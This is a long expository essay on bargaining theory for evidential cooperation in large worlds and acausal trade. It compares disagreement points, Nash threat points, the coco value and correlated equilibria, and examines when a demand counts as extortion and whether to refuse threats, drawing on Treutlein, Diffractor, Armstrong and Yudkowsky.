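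Now compare a compromise with this equilibrium. Let g(t′,t) be the extra amount that a player of type t′ contributes to type *t* under the compromise. Type *t* gains if

g(t,t) + (n − 1) Σ p(t′|t) g(t′,t) > 0.

For a type that makes any sacrifice, g(t,t) is negative. When *n* is large, though, the player's own sacrifice at home hardly counts. What it mainly loses is the help of other players of its type, who make the same sacrifice. Dropping the first term and moving this loss to the right gives

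Σ p(t′|t) g(t′,t) > p(t|t) × |g(t,t)|,

with the sum now over the other types only. If *t* is certain that everyone shares its type, the left side is zero and no trade can help it.

One of Treutlein's examples is a prisoner's dilemma with two types, in which any other player is equally likely to have either. Cooperating gives 2 to every player, including oneself. Defecting gives 3 to each player of one's own type and nothing to the rest. Suppose everyone's choices match perfectly. With one other player, cooperating yields 4 and defecting yields 4.5 on average, so cooperation fails despite the perfect correlation. With ten others, cooperating yields 22 and defecting 18. With a vast number, only beliefs about the other players' types matter. If *q* is the probability that another player has the other type, cooperating rather than defecting gains 2*q* and loses 1 − *q* per player on average,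 so it is worthwhile when *q* exceeds 1/3.

The same condition covers doubts about whether others reason as you do. Suppose *q* is 1/2, but only some players make choices that depend on yours. If half of each type do, the balance is unchanged. If 80% of your own type do and only 20% of the other, then one in five of the players whose choices depend on yours has different values. That is below 1/3, so cooperation is no longer worthwhile. If agents correlate much more with those who share their values, as DiGiovanni worries, the effect is therefore the same as that of a low *q*.

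The condition depends on the model's assumptions, some of which are doubtful. Treutlein calls the shared starting probabilities unrealistic, at least for humans, and warns that the analysis could fail completely without them. The model also needs far fewer types than players. If there were about as many types as players, a player could expect only a few others of any given type, however large *n* was, and its own sacrifice at home might matter again.

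### How quickly the gains shrink

Suppose there are two equally common types and a vast number of players. Each player has one unit of resources and believes that any other player has the other type with probability *q*. Spending *x* units on a type's values is worth √*x* to that type. If everyone keeps a share *s* for their own values, each type expects (1 − *q*)√*s* from its own kind and *q*√(1 − *s*) from the other, leaving out the common factor *n* − 1. The two types are in the same position, so the Nash solution picks the *s* that makes this total largest. The share that each player gives away is then

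q² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

Everyone gives away half when *q* is 1/2, a tenth when *q* is 1/4, and only about 1.2% when *q* is 1/10. Expected utility rises from 1 − *q* without cooperation to √(q² + (1 − q)²) with it. For small *q*, this gain is about *q*²/2, so halving *q* cuts it to about a quarter of its size. Armstrong had found this pattern earlier and called it the "double decrease". If the other type seems half as likely, you expect half as many partners, and each of them also does less for you because you seem less likely to them.

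With logarithmic returns, most of the second decrease disappears. A player with *r* units of resources then gives away a share *q*, which falls more slowly than the share in the square-root case. When *r* is huge, the logarithm of *qr* is only slightly smaller than that of *r*, so a smaller gift is still worth nearly as much to the recipient. The gain falls roughly in proportion to *q*. Treutlein connects this case to Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia", in which resources are so plentiful that reaching some deal matters far more than getting a larger share of it. Trade stops only when *q* falls below 1/*r*.

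The table shows each type's gain from the compromise as a percentage of what it would get without one, worked out from Treutlein's formulas.

| Belief in the other type | Square root | Logarithm, 100 units | Logarithm, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

These percentages depend on the arbitrary starting point of each utility scale, so comparing them across a row means little. The rate of decline is more informative. As the belief falls from 1/2 to 1/10, the gain itself shrinks by a factor of about 37 with square roots, about 12 with logarithms and 100 units, and less than 6 with logarithms and a billion units. Whether moderate doubt about distant agents ruins the case for ECL therefore depends on how fast returns diminish. Treutlein chose both curves as toy examples, and they are little evidence of what returns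 distant agents face.

### How much weight each type gets

Once agents bargain as types, the Nash product needs one factor for each type, and someone has to decide how much each factor counts. Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten proposed raising each type's gain to the power of its prior probability, meaning its probability before any player learns its own type:

(*x*₁ − *d*₁)^p(1) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂)^p(2) × …

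Their main reason is that the solution shouldn't depend on how we describe the types. Suppose we take a type with probability 3/4 and describe it as two types with probability 3/8 each, identical in values and options. If every factor had the same power, the original type would now count twice. With the prior probabilities as powers, the product of the two new factors equals the old factor.

In Treutlein's example, returns again follow the square root, one type has probability 3/4 and the other 1/4, and everyone holds these beliefs whatever their own type. The types expect 0.75 and 0.25 without cooperation, and the weighted product gives them about 0.92 and 0.39. Equal weights would give about 0.88 and 0.48, so the rare type would gain more than the common one. Treutlein adds that the weights seem fair from behind a veil of ignorance, since a more likely type can expect to occupy more regions.

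This partly settles whether the Nash solution should treat a civilisation of like-minded people as one player or billions, because only their total probability now matters, however finely one divides them. But the agents must still agree on that probability, which the formula takes from the shared prior. Harsanyi and Selten also proved their result only for two players. Treutlein expects it to carry over to his model but hasn't shown that it does.

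### A fallback with a shared coin

The two civilisations that want an archive could do better than by guessing if they could both see the same coin. On heads the first makes the copy, and on tails the second does. Neither would want to deviate after seeing the coin, and each has an expected payoff of 2.5. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which a random device picks a combination of actions, each player learns its own part, and no player can gain by deviating as long as the others do their parts. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are independent.

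*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* (Diffractor, 2022) proposes a correlated equilibrium as the disagreement point. The players have transferable utility, so they maximise their total and split equally whatever they gain over the disagreement point. The proposal is an alternative to the coco value, under which each player picks a fallback partly for how badly it hurts the other. Diffractor finds such a fallback suspicious because the player chose it only in the expectation of a deal, and would regret the choice if negotiations sometimes failed. In Diffractor's view, a player should take the other's fallback seriously when the other can truthfully call it "legitimately my best response" to the player's own.

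In the running game, this excludes the harmful column because a3 is never a best response. The only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, (3, 3), and splitting the gains equally from there gives (4, 4).

Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria to Nash equilibria partly because agents who can carry out any joint plan as a compromise can presumably carry one out as a fallback too. There are also practical reasons. A mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so the possible fallbacks form a convex set, which makes more mathematical tools available. And a computer can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard.

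Agents without contact can't observe a shared coin flip. Treutlein points out that if they randomised, they would normally do so independently. They might both compute a digit of π, but they would have to choose the same digit and the same way of deciding who counts as first. In most of ECL this doesn't matter. If utilities are additively separable, an agent's best action doesn't depend on what the others do, so in every correlated equilibrium each agent simply pursues its own values. For such agents, Diffractor's proposal gives the same result as the Nash fallback. It adds something only when utilities aren't separable.

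Treutlein sets aside correlated equilibria as a model of how agents in ECL reason. In a correlated equilibrium, players' actions can be correlated, but a player who considers deviating treats the others' actions as fixed and ignores what the deviation would indicate about them. This seems less of a problem when the equilibrium is used as the disagreement point, which is supposed to describe how agents act when they aren't cooperating.

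Diffractor admits to two big problems. One is that there are usually many correlated equilibria, and no principled way to say that one of them is unfair. The civilisations with the archive could fall back on flipping a coin with any bias, which gives any point between (2, 3) and (3, 2). The fair coin stands out because the two civilisations' positions are identical. If one of them had to give up twice as much to make a copy, the fair choice of coin would no longer be obvious.

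The other problem arises with more than two players. Diffractor would then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives more to players who add a lot to most of the groups they could join. Computing it requires knowing what each group is worth on its own, which depends on what everyone outside the group does. The outsiders might act as one large player, act individually, fight each other or form their own teams, and each assumption gives different numbers. Diffractor calls the proposal dissatisfying for these reasons, though still aimed at the core of the problem. Diffractor went on to develop the ROSE value, which depends only partly on *d*.

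A commenter on the post disputes the argument about best responses. Under some decision theories, agents choose whole policies in advance. In Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, such an agent might adopt the policy of driving straight on if talks fail, because having that policy gets it a better deal. If they did fail, it would drive straight on. So asking what the other side would actually do excludes harmful fallbacks only for agents that can't commit to them.

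### Learning from failed bargains

A comment on Diffractor's post also suggests the more empirical approach of setting *d* at what actually happens when bargaining breaks down. Players would have a good reason to accept the resulting bargain, since they would be comparing it with something they could realistically expect. But when the parties agree, nobody finds out what the conflict would have been like. The comment therefore suggests assuming that some negotiations fail and basing *d* on the observed results of those failures.

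Those results could mislead. Parties who fail to agree may be the ones with the worst relations, so their conflicts may be nastier than most. The record may also include threats that were carried out. If players in the position of player 2 sometimes carried out a3 after talks collapsed, an observer would have to move *d* from (3, 3) towards (−3, 2). Agents in disconnected regions can't even observe each other, so they would have to extrapolate from failures in their own region, such as strikes and wars, and hope that distant agents have seen similar ones.

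### Moving the fallback without a threat

A Nash or correlated equilibrium depends on what the agents want, so an agent may be able to shift *d* in its favour by changing what it wants. A comment on Diffractor's post raises this objection to the Nash fallback. In the running game, suppose that before any bargaining player 2 acquires a slight taste for the harmful column, so that b2 with a3 is worth 3.1 to it instead of 2, and nothing else changes. Then a3 is its best reply to b2, the only equilibrium is b2 with a3, and *d* moves from (3, 3) to (−3, 3.1). The Nash solution moves from (4, 4) to (2, 5), so player 2 gains one unit without ever having to play a3. Player 2 also passes Diffractor's test, because a3 really would be its best response if talks failed.

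This argument carries little weight in the comment, because such rules don't reward honesty about preferences anyway. Without contact, the trick also works only if the other side predicts the change in preferences, which seems possible in acausal trade. In ECL, an agent that decides to reshape its preferences has evidence that similar agents are reshaping theirs, and they could all end up with worse fallbacks. How much this deters them depends on how strongly their decisions are correlated.

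A movable *d* can also make agents turn down things that are good for them. Under Armstrong's rule in *Gains from trade*, for example, Alice has to refuse a gift that would put Carol ahead of her. The Nash solution has a similar but less extreme weakness. If two agents divide 10 units that both value linearly, the Nash solution gives the first agent 5 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2. Suppose the first agent could make failure less bad for both, raising *d* from (0, 0) to (1, 4). Its share would drop from 5 to 3.5, so it would prefer to leave *d* at (0, 0).

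The commenter who thought of Alice's gift suggests fixing *d* before the offer arrives. Whether to accept then becomes part of the bargain, and Alice no longer has a reason to refuse. But someone has to decide how early to fix *d*. An early date excludes later manoeuvres, including changes of preference, though it also ignores real changes in what the agents could achieve alone. Two people who know each other might choose the day they met, but agents in disconnected regions have no shared history from which to pick a date.

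## What happens if the disagreement point is chosen as a threat?

If the disagreement point is an equilibrium, column a3 of the running game doesn't affect it, because player 2 would never play a3 except as a threat. Harsanyi and Selten distinguished two kinds of bargaining. With fixed threats, the situation determines what happens if the parties don't agree. With variable threats, each party can commit in advance to some retaliation, and *d* is whatever those commitments would produce. If player 2 can commit to a3, it can get a better deal without having to play a3.

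### Nash's threat game

Nash's original solution took *d* as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended it to cases where the players can threaten each other. Each player first commits to an action, or a random mixture of actions, to carry out if they don't agree. The payoffs from these two commitments become *d*, and the players receive the Nash bargaining solution for that *d*, so each commits to whatever makes its own final share largest. The threat point is the *d* that results when neither player could improve its share by committing to something else.

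The table below applies this to the running game. Each cell shows the Nash solution if the players commit to that row and column.

| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| b2 | 5, 2 | 4, 4 | 2.5, 4.75 |

For example, b2 with a3 makes *d* equal to (−3, 2). On the frontier between (2, 5) and (4, 4), player 2 gets 6 − *x*/2 when player 1 gets *x*, so the product of the gains is (*x* + 3)(4 − *x*/2). This is largest when *x* is 2.5. Row b2 is better for player 1 in every column, and player 2's best reply to b2 is a3. Mixing actions doesn't help either of them, so the threat point is (−3, 2) and the outcome is (2.5, 4.75). (Treutlein prints the solution as (5.5, 2.75), which measures each player's gain from the threat point.)

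Player 1 therefore gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get at the Nash equilibrium without bargaining. It accepts this only because it believes the alternative is −3.

Player 2 would still gain from committing to a3 if a3 were much worse for it. Along this part of the frontier, player 2's share rises by a quarter of a unit for every unit the threat takes off player 1's fallback, and falls by half a unit for every unit the threat takes off player 2's own. If a3 gave player 2 only 1 instead of 2, committing to it would still bring a share of 4.25, compared with 4 from committing to a2. Committing to a3 stops being better than committing to a2 only if player 2 gets 0.5 or less from a3.

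The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also rewards the threat, but player 2's gain over (4, 4) is about half as large as under the Nash solution. From (−3, 2), player 1 could gain at most 8 and player 2 at most 3. The solution gives each player about 79% of their maximum gain, which leads to (3.29, 4.36) and keeps player 1 above its equilibrium payoff.

In some games the threat point is the equilibrium. When Alice spends all her resources on herself, she does as well as she can alone and also does nothing for Bob, so she has no better threat. The same is true of Bob, and *d* stays at (10, √10). Now suppose Bob can also make something Alice hates, and each unit he spends on it lowers her utility by one. His best threat is to spend 3 of his 5 units on harming her and 2 on himself, which moves *d* to (7, 2). The Nash solution changes only slightly, from (11.31, 3.84) to (11, 4).

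Choosing the disagreement point as a threat makes a large difference when the means of harm is more efficient. If a unit of Bob's resources can reduce Alice's utility by more than about 1.7, she ends up below the 10 she would have had alone. If it can reduce her utility by 10, the solution has both of them spend everything on Bob's aims, leaving Alice with 0 and Bob with 7.63. Additive separability, which made the equilibrium fallback simple, doesn't prevent this, because Bob's harm is just a negative contribution to Alice's utility.

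### The axioms behind the threat point

An earlier version, Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), published by the RAND Corporation, derives the solution both from a model of the negotiation and from a set of axioms. In Treutlein's restatement of the 1953 article, two axioms about threats supplement conditions like those that support the ordinary Nash solution.

One axiom is that taking options away from a player can't make the game worth more to that player. The other is that there is some way to restrict both players to a single threat each without making the game worth more to player 1. The players' labels shouldn't matter, so the same must hold for player 2. This second axiom ensures that a collection of threats can't be worth more to its owner than the best single threat or mixture of threats in it.

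The running game shows how the two axioms work together. If player 2 can only threaten a3, the axiom about fewer options implies that player 2 is no better off than in the full game. The axiom about single threats then lets us restrict player 1 to some single threat without making player 2 better off. This fixes *d*, and the table shows that player 2 gets at least 4.75 from a3 whatever player 1 threatens, so the full game is worth at least 4.75 to player 2. The same argument, starting with player 1 restricted to b2, shows that the game is worth at least 2.5 to player 1. The only feasible outcome that gives both of them this much is (2.5, 4.75).

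For two players, Nash proved that the threat point exists and is unique. The proof works partly because the bargaining outcome always lies on the Pareto frontier, where one player can gain only at the other's expense. This makes the choice of threats a purely competitive game, even though the players cooperate afterwards. Treutlein believes the existence proof carries over to his model of ECL, where many types bargain at once, but that uniqueness may fail with more than two players. If it does fail, distant agents could agree to use threat points and still calculate different ones.

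### The coco value

If the players can pay each other in a common currency, the answer takes a simpler form. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split each game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the cooperative part, both players get the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each gets half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, adds the best result of the first part to the minimax result of the second:

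player 1 gets ½ max(*u*₁ + *u*₂) + ½ val(*u*₁ − *u*₂)

player 2 gets ½ max(*u*₁ + *u*₂) − ½ val(*u*₁ − *u*₂)

Here val(*u*₁ − *u*₂) is the value of a zero-sum game in which player 1 tries to maximize *u*₁ − *u*₂ and player 2 tries to minimize it.

In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Player 1 earns 3 dollars per customer and player 2 earns 1 dollar, and they split the customers if they go to the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn 300 and 100 dollars. The largest total is 680 dollars, with player 1 at the beach and player 2 at the airport. If each player instead tries to maximize their lead over the other, both choose the beach, and player 1 is ahead by 200 dollars. The coco value gives each player half of the largest total, then adds half of this lead to player 1's share and subtracts it from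 player 2's. Player 1 therefore gets 340 + 100 = 440 dollars and player 2 gets 340 − 100 = 240. To reach this split, player 1 takes the beach and pays player 2 160 dollars. The result looks reasonable, partly because the vendors' threats are what they would have done anyway.

In the running game, the largest total is 8, at (4, 4). In the contest, player 1 chooses b2 and player 2 chooses a3, which puts player 1 behind by 5. The coco value is therefore (1.5, 6.5), so the players choose (4, 4) and player 1 pays 2.5 units to player 2. Without column a3, the contest would be a draw and each player would keep 4, so merely having a3 available is worth 2.5 units to player 2. Agents without contact couldn't make the payment, and without it they can't reach (1.5, 6.5), because no outcome gives player 2 more than 5.

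The coco value doesn't reward every threat. Kalai and Kalai's longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), compares two games in which only player 1 has a choice. In both, one option gives both players a payoff of 2. In the first game, the other option gives (2, 0), so player 1 can hurt player 2 without losing anything, and the coco value is (3, 1). In the second, the other option gives player 2 zero and player 1 a large loss, and the coco value is (2, 2). A rule that compared only what each player could guarantee itself would give (3, 1) in both games. Kalai and Kalai describe the coco value as distinguishing credible from noncredible threats, but its test of credibility is weak. A threat raises a player's payoff whenever carrying it out would hurt that player less than the other. For example, if using an option would cost you 900 dollars and the other player 1,000, having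 that option still earns you 50 dollars.

According to Kalai and Kalai, all the major solutions for two-player games with threats agree on the coco value once utility is transferable. These include solutions built on Nash's rule, on Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and on a rule that equalises the gains. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* points out that, with a common currency, any rule that treats the players alike will maximise the total and split the surplus over *d* equally. In the running game, the total at (−3, 2) is −1, so the surplus is 9 and each player gains 4.5. The solutions agree because their rules give the same split and *d* is set by a contest of threats in all of them. Their agreement therefore isn't independent evidence that *d* should be chosen that way, though it might seem to make the coco value a strong focal point.

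### One solution for all these cases

Nash's threat solution is closely related to the coco value even without payments. In the running game, suppose each unit of player 2's utility counts as two, which matches the rate at which the players can trade utility between (2, 5) and (4, 4). The largest total is then 12, and the contest leaves player 1 behind by 7. The coco formula gives 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 to player 1 and 6 + 3.5 = 9.5 doubled units, or 4.75 original units, to player 2. With these weights, the coco value is the same as Nash's outcome, which the players can reach without paying each other.

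Harsanyi extended Nash's solution to any number of players in 1963, without assuming transferable utility. Kalai and Kalai describe his method as based on the Shapley value and note that it gives the coco value for two players with transferable utility. Diffractor reached a similar unification in two earlier posts, and describes them as showing that the Nash solution, the coco value and the Shapley value are "special cases of each other".

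With transferable utility, the general version divides the players into two opposing teams in every possible way. Each team tries to maximize its lead over the other, and a player's payoff is a weighted average of how well its teams do. With three players, each player gets a third of the largest total for all three, plus a third of its lead when it plays alone against the other two, plus a sixth of its team's lead in each of the two contests where it has an ally. A negative lead lowers the player's payoff. The contests are hypothetical and are used only to calculate the payoffs.

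### The incentive to become dangerous

These rules reward players for finding new ways to hurt each other. In Diffractor's example, you gain an option that you don't care about but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. Having this option improves your position in the contest by $1,000, so under the coco value you can demand $500 for not using it.

The reward grows with the number of potential victims. Suppose three players have nothing else at stake, and player 1 acquires a weapon that would cost each of the others 1,000 dollars. Player 1 is ahead by 2,000 when alone against the other two, and by 1,000 with either one as an ally. Its payoff is 2,000/3 + 1,000/6 + 1,000/6 = 1,000 dollars, and each of the others pays it 500. With a hundred potential victims, it would collect 50,000 in total.

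If weapons are expensive, the race to acquire them can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two players each decide whether to buy a weapon for 100 dollars before they bargain. If only one buys, it gains 400 dollars after paying for the weapon, and the other loses 500. If both buy, the threats cancel out and each has wasted 100 dollars. Whatever the other does, a player ends up 400 dollars better off by buying than by not buying, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. Agents who treat their own choices as evidence about each other's might avoid buying, but only if the correlation is strong. With these numbers, not buying is better only if the players match each other's choices with a probability above 90%.

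Economists have studied this incentive in models of armed conflict. In Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos's *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (2002), agents invest in "guns", which can improve their threat payoffs but shrink what there is to share. When the two sides' positions are symmetric, Anbarci and colleagues find that both do best under the equal sacrifice solution, in which each side gives up the same amount relative to the best payoff it could have hoped for. Of the rules they compare, this one gives the threat point the least influence. They suggest that norms against threats can reduce the losses from conflict, even when those norms look like mere rhetoric.

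A later paper, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, adds potential gains from trade between the two sides. When these gains are large, at least one of equal sacrifice and splitting the surplus can lead to no arming, but Nash bargaining always leads to some. When the gains are small enough, all the rules lead to arming. So the choice of rule can affect how much there is to divide as well as who gets it.

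Whether the incentive to acquire weapons applies to agents who have no contact depends on how they learn about each other's options. In acausal trade, a partner that models you in detail may notice your new weapon and adjust its offer. In ECL, distant agents have only a general idea of what agents like you can do, so acquiring a weapon changes their behaviour only insofar as it is evidence about what they believe or do. But if all agents use threat points, the kinds of agents known to be dangerous still get more than harmless ones.

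### Can more options hurt?

Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that having more options never hurts a player. Nash has the same principle in another form, that restricting a player's options never helps them. It is also one of Kalai and Kalai's five axioms, and only the coco value satisfies all five. The other four require that the players reach the largest total payoff, that adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to their value, that adding an action equivalent to a mixture of existing ones changes nothing, and that a player with the higher payoff in every cell gets the higher value.

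A modified version of the running game shows what the axiom contributes to their proof. In this version, player 2 can play only a3, and player 1 has an extra action that gives payoffs of (1.5, 6.5).

- Player 2 is now at least 5 units ahead whatever player 1 does. By the axioms about constants and about being ahead in every cell, player 2's value must be at least 5 units higher than player 1's. The largest total is 8, so player 2 gets at least 6.5.
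- Give player 2 back a1 and a2. If more options never hurt, player 2 still gets at least 6.5.
- Take away player 1's button. Player 1 can't gain from losing an option, and the largest total is still 8 because (4, 4) is available, so player 2 still gets at least 6.5.

A similar argument guarantees player 1 at least 1.5, which leaves only the coco value. Diffractor objects to the step that gives player 2 back its other actions. You might pay a lot to someone who would otherwise have no choice but to hurt you, but it doesn't follow that you would pay someone who could do something else. Player 1 has a reason to press the button when player 2 can only play a3, but that reason becomes much weaker once player 2 can play a2.

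Diffractor's counterexample to the axiom is the game of Chicken. If your car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve and you do well. If you get a steering wheel, the opponent will demand that you swerve some of the time, and you do worse.

Under the coco value, getting a steering wheel doesn't hurt player 1, but only because player 2 could already gain by threatening a crash that would harm them both. Suppose both players get 1 if both swerve. If only one swerves, it gets 0 and the other gets 2, and a crash gives each of them −10. The coco value is (1, 1) when both can swerve. It is still (1, 1) when player 1 has no steering wheel, because player 2 can threaten to crash, which would leave player 1 no better off than player 2. Player 2 then swerves, and player 1 transfers one unit to it in return.

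Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that ordinary equilibrium play violates the axiom. They imagine an arbiter who wants the players to reveal everything they can do, since this maximises the total achieved. It is natural for such an arbiter to reward players for revealing options, or at least not to punish them. This is a good argument for rewarding the disclosure of options that create value, such as a vendor's willingness to work at the airport, but a weak one in the case of a3, which adds nothing to what the players can achieve together. Rewarding player 2 for revealing a3 gives that player a reason to look for more options like it.

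The axiom is easier to defend for agents that choose their policies in advance, because a driver committed to going straight loses nothing by having a steering wheel. But the other driver can make the same commitment, and the axiom doesn't determine which of them should give way.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The case for threat points therefore depends largely on whether the players can commit to their threats. If both can, leaving a3 out of *d* misdescribes what would happen if they failed to agree. Nash's game assumes that they can. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) formalise a suggestion about equilibrium selection that Nash made but didn't pursue, which they think gives his solution a more solid foundation. They then apply similar reasoning to two players who interact indefinitely and can sign contracts. They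 argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in this setting than in Nash's one-off game.

That helps little with ECL, where distant agents have no continuing relationship and no contracts. Treutlein models ECL as a single decision, although he does assume that agents can commit themselves to their part of the compromise. They have a reason to commit to cooperating that they don't have for committing to a harmful fallback, because cooperating gives an agent evidence that others cooperate too. A commitment to a harmful fallback is useful only if others take account of it, and in ECL nobody can show them that it exists. In acausal trade, however, the other side might predict it.

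The main objection, from Diffractor, is that carrying out the threat is not a best response once bargaining has failed, because player 2 would get 2 from a3 but could get 3 from a2. Treutlein doubts that humans can credibly commit to such actions. He also thinks it reasonable that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and expects threats to matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining. But he proves that the threat-based outcome can be a dependency equilibrium, so beliefs that support it are at least coherent.

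However, occasional failures wouldn't deter player 2. Suppose talks are equally likely to fail with or without the threat. Committing to a3 raises player 2's payoff by 0.75 when talks succeed and lowers it by 1 when they fail, so the commitment is worthwhile unless they fail more than about 43% of the time. If talks would always succeed without the threat, the commitment is still worthwhile as long as player 1 gives in at least 73% of the time. Player 2 may regret the commitment when it has to play a3, even if it was right to expect a gain on average.

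## When is a demand a threat, and should it be refused?

Committing to a3 is worthwhile only if player 1 usually gives in, so player 1 could remove the incentive by refusing. But it can't refuse every demand that comes with a consequence for refusal, because such demands are common in ordinary bargaining. For example, a buyer who names a final price implies that they will walk away if the seller declines. To adopt a policy of refusing threats, player 1 first needs a way to tell them from offers.

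### Worse than what?

In *Extortion and trade negotiations* (2016), Armstrong describes extortion as a short game. One agent can leave things at a default outcome or make a demand backed by a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if it resists, the first agent decides whether to carry out the threat. Surrender has to be the best outcome for the extorter, who would otherwise have no reason to make the demand, and it has to leave the victim worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat has to be worse for the extorter than either backing down or the default. If it would also leave the victim worse off than the default, the threat is extortion.

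Column a3 meets all these conditions if the default is (3, 3). Surrender gives (2.5, 4.75), carrying out the threat gives (−3, 2), and backing down returns the players to (3, 3). But if the default is (−3, 2), surrender raises player 1's payoff by 5.5, so the same demand looks like a generous trade.

Raising the default can turn hard bargaining into extortion. Suppose player 2 rejects (4, 4) and insists on (3.5, 4.25), saying that it will otherwise play a2. If the default is (3, 3), this is only hard bargaining, since both players do better by agreeing, but if the default is (4, 4), it meets every condition for extortion. Armstrong gives a starker case, in which two people must trade food for water or both die. He asks whether an outcome that neither would allow can be the default.

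In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong distinguishes extortion, where someone demands something and threatens to hurt you, from brinksmanship, where they demand a better offer and threaten to abandon the deal. He considers extortion much more powerful because the default is different. The running game fits this view. If player 2 could make one final demand, threatening to walk away to (3, 3) would get it at most 4.5, because player 1 wouldn't accept less than 3, whereas threatening a3 could get it 5, its highest payoff in any outcome.

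The definition misses milder uses of a3. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, committing to a3 leads to (3.29, 4.36). Player 1 still gets more than 3, so this isn't a threat when the default is (3, 3), although player 2 would have got only 4 without it. An agent that uses a3 to take only part of the other's gains from trade therefore counts as a trader. Using (4, 4) as the default would make the definition cover these uses, but it would also make the brinksman an extorter.

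People often argue about what the default is. In the Cuban missile crisis, Armstrong writes, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it was that countries could station missiles in allied territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. A negotiator who says he would accept your terms but may not be able to control his army is trying to change the default without making a threat. Armstrong thinks having some default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know what it is.

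Agents without contact can't tell each other which default they are using, meaning what they do when they aren't cooperating. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, Nguyen and Aldred imagine a distant agent with three options. It can pay 1 dollar so that you get 10, keep its dollar without affecting you, or keep its dollar and give you 1 at no cost to itself. You might expect an uncooperative agent to still give you the free dollar, while the distant agent takes not cooperating to mean leaving you unaffected. If it withholds the free dollar, you could mistake this for a punishment, though the agent believes it has done nothing to you.

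### Would it do the same anyway?

Another test depends on why an agent acts. An action is a threat if the agent would not take it when the other side couldn't respond. Diffractor's argument about fallbacks in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* uses much the same idea. If player 1 were a machine stuck on b2, player 2 would play a2. So a2 isn't a threat, but a3 is, however small the share that player 2 wants to gain with it. A bank's repossession of a house isn't a threat either if the bank would want the house back even from a borrower it had no hope of influencing.

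Neither definition distinguishes just demands from unjust ones. Armstrong points out that you can extort someone into treating you fairly, and that many civil rights-era boycotts would count as extortion under some defaults. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions criminal prosecution, a "legitimate" threat, as a borderline case. Prosecution is expensive, so it counts as a threat to the extent that the state does it only to deter people. An agent that refused all threats would therefore refuse some demands that most people think reasonable.

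The test is also hard to apply to an agent that has innocent motives but is in its position because others give in to such demands. In Armstrong's example, a photographer catches an adulterous couple on film and sells them the pictures. If the couple just happened to be in the shot, he could say that he is charging a reasonable fee for suppressing a picture he would otherwise have used. But suppose only photographers who hang around places where couples meet can make a profit, and the others change jobs. The ones who remain may not intend to threaten anyone, yet they are in business because couples pay. The same difficulty arises if player 2 has a slight taste for a3. It would play a3 anyway, so we would have to ask where it got the taste.

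### The case for refusing

Suppose player 2 knows that committing to a3 will never make player 1 accept a worse deal. Player 2 would get 2 by committing and 4 by bargaining without the threat, so it doesn't commit, and player 1 also gets 4. Refusing looks like a mistake only once player 2 has committed, when player 1 gets 2.5 by giving in and −3 by refusing. An agent that decides only then will give in, so anyone who can predict this has a reason to threaten it.

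Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Two agents who can read each other's source code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. The first agent reads the second's code and finds that the second plans to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, which would give the first agent 9 and the second 14. If the second agent predicts that the first will refuse this deal, it will defect in every round. Yudkowsky thinks the first agent should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because otherwise everyone who can read its code will offer it 9 and nobody will offer it 12.

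Yudkowsky turns this into a general rule that an agent should end up worse off than at the fair outcome only if the other side does too. If bargaining fails, the same condition applies to doing worse than the Nash equilibrium. He notes that this rules out giving in to blackmail. In the running game, with (4, 4) as the fair outcome, player 1 can't accept (2.5, 4.75), because player 2 would gain from the unfairness. It can accept the risk of (−3, 2), where both do worse than at the equilibrium. The rule doesn't define the fair outcome, which Yudkowsky assumes, so agents who adopt the rule still need to agree on something like Armstrong's default.

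Refusal deters only agents who can predict it and respond to incentives. Some agents may misjudge their victims, or may have committed to carrying out threats before considering whom they would meet. Suppose a fraction *q* of the agents in player 2's position threaten a3 whatever player 1's policy, and carry it out if refused. If player 1 always gives in, every agent makes the threat and player 1 gets 2.5. If player 1 always refuses, it gets 4 against the agents it deters and −3 against the rest, or 4 − 7*q* on average. Refusing is better only if *q* is below 3/14, or about 21%.

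If Player 1 gave in only to agents it can't deter, other agents would gain by making themselves impossible to deter. Player 1 would then have to distinguish agents that were always going to be stubborn from those that became stubborn to benefit from this policy. The example of the photographers shows how hard that can be.

### Two refusers on one road

Two agents who refuse threats may crash when they play Chicken. With the earlier payoffs, each driver gets 1 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 2. The first driver goes straight, reasoning that the second driver's best response is to swerve. If the second driver says that it would rather crash than give way, the first sees this as only an attempt to influence it, which it should therefore ignore. The second driver reasons the same way, so both go straight and crash.

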